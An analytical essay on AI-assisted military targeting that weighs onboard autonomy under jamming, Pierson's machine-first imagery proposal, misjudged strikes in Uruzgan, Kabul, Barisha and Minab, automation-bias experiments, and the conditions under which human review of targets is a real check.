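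*Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a framework for autonomy in unmanned aircraft, separates core functions, which fly and navigate the aircraft, from mission functions, such as managing sensors and releasing weapons. A third group lets aircraft work together, and each group has five levels of autonomy. A Reaper that loses its satellite link needs only core functions to reach its preprogrammed area and circle there. It would need highly automated mission functions to use the imagery from its camera. Without them, it can only wait for the link to be restored or return to base.

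| Mission | Judge alone | Wait for the link | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | May follow the wrong truck | Uses fuel and may miss events elsewhere | Coverage stops and the images arrive late |
| Strike | May kill the wrong people, with nobody able to call it off | The target may leave or fire | The target survives for now |
| Verification pass | May report the wrong damage | Uses fuel, possibly under fire | The commander waits hours for the images |

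In reconnaissance, it is often best to let software judge imagery without a human. The software can pick the most suspicious truck, follow it and store the video. If it picks the wrong one, part of the flight is wasted, but analysts can find the mistake after landing. An aircraft that turned back instead would have collected less information.

A verification pass usually needs no judgment on board. An aircraft sent to check whether a bridge was destroyed can film it and carry the images home, since a delay of a few hours rarely matters. If the aircraft is unlikely to survive the trip, a satellite may be able to photograph the bridge later. Kraus notes that satellites are less likely than drones to be jammed or shot down. Onboard software has to grade the damage only if the aircraft is supposed to act on the grade, for example by striking again, and the possible harms are then those of a strike.

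For a strike, the answer depends on what happens if the software is wrong. Suppose that the missile always works and that, as in the earlier launcher example, a surviving target means a loss of 5. Attacking the wrong object means a loss of 50 near a town, but only a loss of 2, for the wasted missile, in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have left. If *p* is the chance that the software has identified the target correctly, attacking is better than returning when 5*p* is greater than the loss from a mistake times (1 − *p*).

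- Near the town: *p* must be above 50 ÷ 55, or about 0.91
- In the empty sea: *p* must be above 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29

The detector in the earlier example was right in 16 percent of its alarms, which isn't good enough at sea or near the town. With a reliable intercept to narrow the search, it was right in about 90 percent, which is good enough at sea but falls just short near the town. A commander would have to choose these losses before take-off, and the law might still forbid the attack. The claim that jamming makes autonomous attack necessary is therefore too general, because near the town returning is the better choice even with a fairly good detector.

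Jamming may also slow a link without cutting it. If video needs 3 million bits per second and the jammed link carries only 10,000, live video is impossible, but a 200-kilobyte still image gets through in 160 seconds. A person could use that image to judge a parked launcher, though not a moving car. The aircraft would need onboard software mainly to choose which image to send, a much smaller job than deciding whether to attack.

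Whether software is ready for even this job depends partly on organization. Maven's developers tried to move their algorithms onto drones, with limited success. Manson tells Bateman that it was hard to fit the software to many different aircraft, that algorithms arrived late, and that agencies fought each other. Companies also preferred their own algorithms to Maven's.

### Pierson's case for machine-first detection

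*Sensing the Threat* is mainly about institutional obstacles like these. In it, Pierson makes probably the most detailed recent case for automating imagery work. She used to head analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, so she once led the kind of analysts whose routine she wants to change. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, published the paper in 2026. The views in it are her own, not those of the think tank, her former agency or the government.

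Pierson wants software to do the first pass over imagery by default, with people scanning by hand only when a case requires it and someone can justify it. She thinks computer vision is mature for detecting change across a wide area, such as new construction at a base, and for tracking ships, vehicles or launchers over time. Analysts would then focus on what the findings mean, what the enemy intends and what the consequences might be.

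In her view, the main barriers to this are institutional. Imagery sits in separate classified systems, so developers often can't get the examples they need to retrain a model. Analysts are trained to examine each image themselves and are recognized for their personal judgment, so they have little reason to become supervisors of software. Nobody has written adequate doctrine on how to use a machine's confidence score. Approval procedures don't allow changes to a model after it passes, and no single official is responsible for moving successful trials into regular use.

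This diagnosis fits detection better than identification. Pierson accepts that targeting needs finer distinctions and constantly updated examples. Better access to data would help, but the resulting model's reliability would still be a technical question. She gives no error rates, and in the only public comparison, from 2024, the Army's analysts identified objects much more accurately than Maven.

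She models the new arrangement on radiology. Software has become good at finding tumors and fractures, and it is most effective when it examines the images first and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis and the patient. She argues that hospitals have adopted it unevenly because they struggled to adjust incentives, legal liability and professional habits. The comparison is useful, but an enemy can disguise targets to fool the software, a problem radiologists don't face. Hospitals can also follow patients and learn which diagnoses were wrong, whereas a missile may destroy the evidence that a target was misidentified.

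She uses China and Israel to illustrate the risks of delay. She says China has spread computer vision across many units and missions without waiting for it to be perfect. In the South China Sea, it combines satellite images, ships' transponder signals and data from coastal sensors to learn the normal pattern of traffic, then flags loitering ships and new construction on disputed reefs and islands. She concedes that individual Chinese systems may be less sophisticated than American ones and that fielding them quickly has reduced transparency. Her evidence, mostly open-source reporting, suggests that China uses these systems widely, but it doesn't show how often their warnings are right or whether commanders make better decisions because of them.

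Pierson writes that Israel treated automation as a necessity because it has fewer analysts and faces constant threats. Software there detects movement near known sites and alerts people, who check the detection and decide what to do. She acknowledges the controversy over accountability and civilian harm, but thinks automation becomes unavoidable once the work exceeds what people can handle. But the amount of work is partly a choice. Jon Bateman, who once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Manson in their interview that AI had let Israel strike in Gaza at a speed and scale probably beyond what its military could responsibly process.

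Pierson's remedies are mostly managerial. Every project would start with a sponsor in an operational unit, criteria for entering regular use, and a date on which it would end if it had not met them. Permission to use a model would include permission to retrain it. New satellites and other sensors would process images on board, so they could keep working through jamming and send down less data. One official would have authority to enforce common tests and close duplicate programs.

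Her summary is "Machines see first. Humans decide." Software would scan the imagery, which people do badly at this volume, and people would still interpret it and decide whether to strike. Her favorite example supports this division. In 1962, photo interpreters who found Soviet missiles in Cuba gave President Kennedy 13 days to act, and she warns that the next crisis may allow 13 hours. Software might be essential for finding the missiles that quickly, but 13 hours is still plenty of time for people to debate what the missiles mean.

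Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. This would remove the analyst who validates a label before a commander sees it. The commander could ask for a second look at a warning about ships leaving port, but might be the only person to question the label on a target that may be gone in five minutes.

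Pierson's rule should be amended to require regular manual checks of a sample of the imagery in which the software found nothing. If analysts must justify every manual scan, they will seldom look at this imagery, and nobody will know how much the software misses. Having people examine the sample without seeing the software's results would provide that figure and take few hours.

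## How human judgment fails: misread video and hurried approval

Pierson's rule that machines see first and humans decide works only if the humans decide well. The same is true of the Pentagon's policy that people select every target. Investigations of past strikes and a few experiments give some idea of how well people judge what they see, when they read video unaided and when they check what software has found.

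Of the four strikes described below, only the one in Kabul in 2021 came from an unmanned aircraft. Helicopters fired in Uruzgan in 2010 and at Barisha in 2019, and a cruise missile hit a school in Minab in 2026. This section includes the other three because they also depended on someone judging what was at the target.

### Uruzgan: two children in the convoy

On February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Three vehicles were traveling along a main road about seven miles away, according to the Southeast Missourian. A Predator drone crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada watched them. Stars and Stripes reports that the special forces took the convoy for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, according to CTV News. The attack killed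 up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

The vehicles were carrying 30 civilians. The crew could see the vehicles, some of the passengers and the direction of travel, but only inferred that the purpose was hostile. There was also evidence against that inference, including two children whom observers saw among the vehicles before the attack. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated, concluded that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes him calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional".

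The ground commander, not the crew, ordered the attack, and he depended on others to tell him what the video showed. McHale found that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the commander the evidence and analysis he needed. A statement by the US Air Force (2010) also attributes the fault to both ground and air units, citing problems with communication, experience and decision-making. Several groups were therefore involved, but they relied heavily on one crew's account, so they added little independent checking.

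The investigation had consequences for some of those involved. *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) describes an unusually forceful rebuke and notes that a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

The Kabul strike came three days after a bombing at the city's airport killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians during the American withdrawal. In a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led the command, said his forces had expected another attack. In the 36 hours before the strike, they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of it conflicting. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

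On the morning of August 29, as many as six Reapers were watching a compound that ISIS-K planners were thought to use. A white Corolla arrived, and the strike team followed it for the rest of the day.

| Time | What the cameras showed | How the strike team read it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stops at the compound and its occupants collect a bag | The car matches the warnings |
| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | This fits a new report that an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies |
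| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | The car returns there and men load its trunk | The items are explosives |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a yard 3 kilometers from the airport, and a man approaches | The man is a co-conspirator |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits, followed by an unexpectedly large fireball | Explosives in the car have gone off |

The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The compound where the men loaded the trunk included an aid group's office. The fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

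The intelligence about the first compound was good, since militants fired rockets from there the next day. The mistake was connecting the compound to this car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people in his review of the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his finding of "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

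A hypothetical example shows how eight hours of watching can make this worse. Suppose an analyst starts by giving the driver a 10 percent chance of being an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then watches the driver run five errands and judges each one to be twice as likely for an attacker as for an innocent driver.

- Odds after five errands: 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 to 9, or 32 to 9
- Chance that the driver is an attacker: 32 ÷ (32 + 9) ≈ 78 percent

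But aid workers also carry bags and jugs. If they do so as often as attackers, the errands don't help the analyst tell the two apart, so the chance after eight hours is still 10 percent, even though the analyst has become much more confident.

McKenzie said that "this was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had worked under extreme time pressure and had been unable to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because following one car for eight hours shows where it goes but not who normally visits the places where it stops. In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said acknowledged that he had weeks to study what the strike team had to digest in hours.

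The strike team also missed a child in the compound, who Said found was visible in video from two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," he said, according to CBS News. Nobody saw the child in Kabul in real time, whereas the crew in Uruzgan discounted children whom someone had seen. Software that detects people might have drawn attention to the child, although McKenzie said the forms reviewers later found were partly obscured and only briefly visible.

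The first damage assessment repeated the original mistake. On the day of the strike, a Central Command spokesman cited "significant secondary explosions" as a sign that the car had held a substantial amount of explosives, and said there were no indications of civilian casualties. But Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that analysts believed within three hours that three children had died. That account draws on a Central Command inquiry. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the newspaper obtained 66 redacted pages of the inquiry through a lawsuit. McKenzie says that his command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. But he and other leaders kept defending it, and he did not call it a mistake until September 17, 19 days after the strike.

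Said found no violation of law and blamed an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He also warned against drawing general conclusions from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes that warning, arguing that his own account raises profound questions about the program's methods. The Uruzgan strike partly supports that view, because it involved a similar mistake 11 years earlier in very different circumstances. But investigators study strikes that went wrong, so two investigations can't establish how often crews misread video.

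### Why people stop checking a machine

A detector that flagged the child in Kabul would have helped only if someone had taken the alert seriously. People who use such software can trust it too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. Researchers call the first mistake an error of commission, such as when an analyst approves a water truck that software has labeled a launcher. The second is an error of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

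Relying on automation and rejecting it have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defense missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to errors in the system's automated identification and partly to an organization that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

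Automation bias is hard to fix with better software because people become less vigilant when the software is reliable. An analyst who confirms a hundred correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

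This can cancel much of the benefit of a better detector, as another invented example shows:

| | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Share the analyst catches | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre software, alert analyst | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good software, inattentive analyst | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The good software makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the final result is only slightly better. The software would still be worth having, and the analyst would have more time for other work. But a commander who assumed that the analyst was still catching 80 percent of the mistakes would expect 4 wrong labels when there were actually 16.

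### What the experiments measured

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take a machine's advice on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants compared features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

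In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice would be right.

People least familiar with AI had a 19 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving the algorithm's input. The chance rose to 29 percent among people who were more familiar, then fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while those who know more recognize its limits.

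The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone that unsure might sensibly follow a well-tested system. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

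Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also separated good decisions from bad ones, but only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
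| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging how well a human check works. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Even when participants had a guide to consult, about one in 12 wrong recommendations led a cadet to change their answer, compared with more than one in six for the public.

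The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI tools were much more common. The cadets were also students taking a short survey for a little course credit, not tired analysts at the end of a shift, and no lives depended on their answers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and infer that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 counted. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

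More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when they heard it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference among the public. Trained people may therefore use information about a system's reliability if they get it, which is a practical reason to give analysts Maven's current error rates.

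The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Its results therefore don't cover an analyst who skips ten hours of video because the software scored it as empty.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Participants in these experiments had at least 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. A widely quoted goal for Maven, 1,000 decisions an hour, could leave much less. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the time available for each decision depends on how many people share the work:

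- One person: 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 seconds
- Twenty people, each handling different decisions: 20 × 3.6 = 72 seconds
- Twenty people working in pairs: 10 × 3.6 = 36 seconds

These figures assume that nobody takes a break or waits for a picture to load. If one commander must approve everything, the commander has 3.6 seconds for each item, however many analysts are added. If the analysts first dismiss 900 of the 1,000, the commander has 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100.

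Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, which included dismissing targets as well as choosing them. The figure comes from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. Probasco's team interviewed corps members, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without naming them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal as helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". Neither source gives a measurement of anyone doing this, although the goal is sometimes mistaken for a rate the military has achieved.

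The best-known wartime figure is much lower, at one target every 86 seconds. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Twenty people each working an eight-hour shift would have had just under 10 minutes per target, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war.

How much time is enough depends on the decision. An analyst can dismiss an alarm that is obviously a tree in 3.6 seconds, and if most of the 1,000 decisions an hour are like that, the goal isn't absurd. But 3.6 seconds is too short to find out who is in a building. The Kabul team spent eight hours on one car, enough time for 8,000 decisions at that rate.

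### The school in Minab

More time doesn't help a reviewer who has only an old map. That may have been the problem at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026.

The main facts about the strike are well supported. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. Other counts are slightly higher. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that the school was once inside the base, until a wall separated it sometime between 2013 and 2016.

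AI's role at Minab is disputed. The preliminary Central Command assessment pointed to a poorly supervised, AI-generated target list, while other officials blamed human error. These accounts don't establish who reviewed the target, how long they had or which images they looked at. Someone could also have made the same mistake with a list compiled without AI, so it would be premature to call Minab a case of automation bias.

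On either account, a recent satellite image could have shown the wall, which was at least nine years old. A second reviewer using the same outdated map would probably have agreed with the first. Software might even have prevented the strike, since detecting new construction is one of the tasks Pierson considers mature. Protecting the school would have required a person or a program to check current evidence.

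The strike increased concern in Congress about hurried approval. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told lawmakers on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Their testimony is a warning and does not measure how often hurried approvals are wrong. But it points to a gap in Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decisions, because a human can make the final decision and still have no practical way to discover that it is wrong.

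### A better detector and a wrong target

During the 2019 raid against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, helicopters struck the farm worker and his two friends as they were driving home from work at an olive press, about 300 meters from the raid. The attack began when the Maven software detected their vehicle. Human observers had missed it, Shabibi reports, and most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound.

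The public learned of Maven's role in the attack only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book on the project. After an investigation by NPR, the US military reviewed the attack a second time but never released the results.

If this account is right, the commander might never have known about the vehicle without the detection. The raid force had reason to worry about an unknown vehicle nearby at night, but finding out who was inside would have taken time or another source. Better detection can therefore put more civilians at risk if the force doesn't also improve the judgments that follow.

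### Why the Somalia figures do not settle the question

One case can't show whether Maven generally increased civilian harm. Somalia offers more data because Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, has tracked US strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays counts that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026 for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017. The counts cover alleged US strikes of any kind, so some may not have been drone strikes.

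| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a higher death toll per strike, so the figures don't support the claim that targeting became safer.

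But other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

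Looser rules alone could produce both results. Commanders allowed to attack on weaker evidence will order more strikes, and a larger share of those strikes will probably hit civilians. Software that finds more targets could have the same effects. Since the rules and the software changed at almost the same time, comparing the totals before and after can't separate their effects.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes under the same rules that did not. Outsiders can't do this because the number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is classified, as Shabibi notes, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, and differences in how the Bureau and Airwars collected reports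 could also affect the trend.

Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny cites, gives one reason to suspect the software. Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 percent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. However, developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so the terrain there was familiar. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but this general statement can't replace figures for individual strikes.

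### What makes a check real

A reviewer first needs enough time for each judgment. A force can measure this in exercises by timing how long trained analysts take to catch planted errors. If a proper check takes five minutes, one analyst can check 12 targets an hour and 20 analysts can check 240. Checking 1,000 an hour would take 84 analysts, so a commander with only 20 has to let the less urgent targets wait. If the 20 analysts had to approve all 1,000 in an hour, they would have only 72 seconds to check each one.

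The evidence must also be independent of whatever produced the first answer. Said's review recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias, according to The Post Millennial. One way is to show a second analyst the video without sharing the first team's theory. Someone who had seen the men in Kabul loading a car, but had heard nothing about a white Corolla, might have suggested several ordinary explanations. The second analyst would also need other sources, because the video can't show what is in a closed bag. For a fixed target such as the school, a recent image may be enough.

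The reviewer must then have the authority to refuse. A junior analyst who has to justify every rejection to an impatient commander may soon stop rejecting anything. Orders can also discourage rejections. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization, not the operator's psychology. An unclear picture should be enough reason to delay a strike, at least when waiting is not itself dangerous.

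Rejection rates can show whether people use this authority, but only alongside a separate test of the software's accuracy, because a low rate is harmless if the software is almost always right. Suppose independent tests show that 10 percent of the software's labels are wrong, while analysts reject only 2 percent. Even if every rejection is correct, analysts are approving at least 8 wrong labels in every 100.

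People also need to learn when they were wrong, and the military has often been poor at finding out. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, although its own documents tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. The two it acknowledged were a woman and a child who died in a drone strike in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that a Pentagon inquiry found those responsible had followed standard procedures. If so, the procedures needed attention, because another crew could follow them and make the same mistake.

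During training, a force can insert old images with known answers into an analyst's queue to get feedback without waiting for a mistaken strike. These can include images with convincing but wrong labels and scenes marked empty that contain a target. If an analyst accepts 15 of 50 planted errors, the analyst and the commander learn that the check misses about 30 percent of such errors. They can also see whether the miss rate rises late in a shift or when the queue speeds up.
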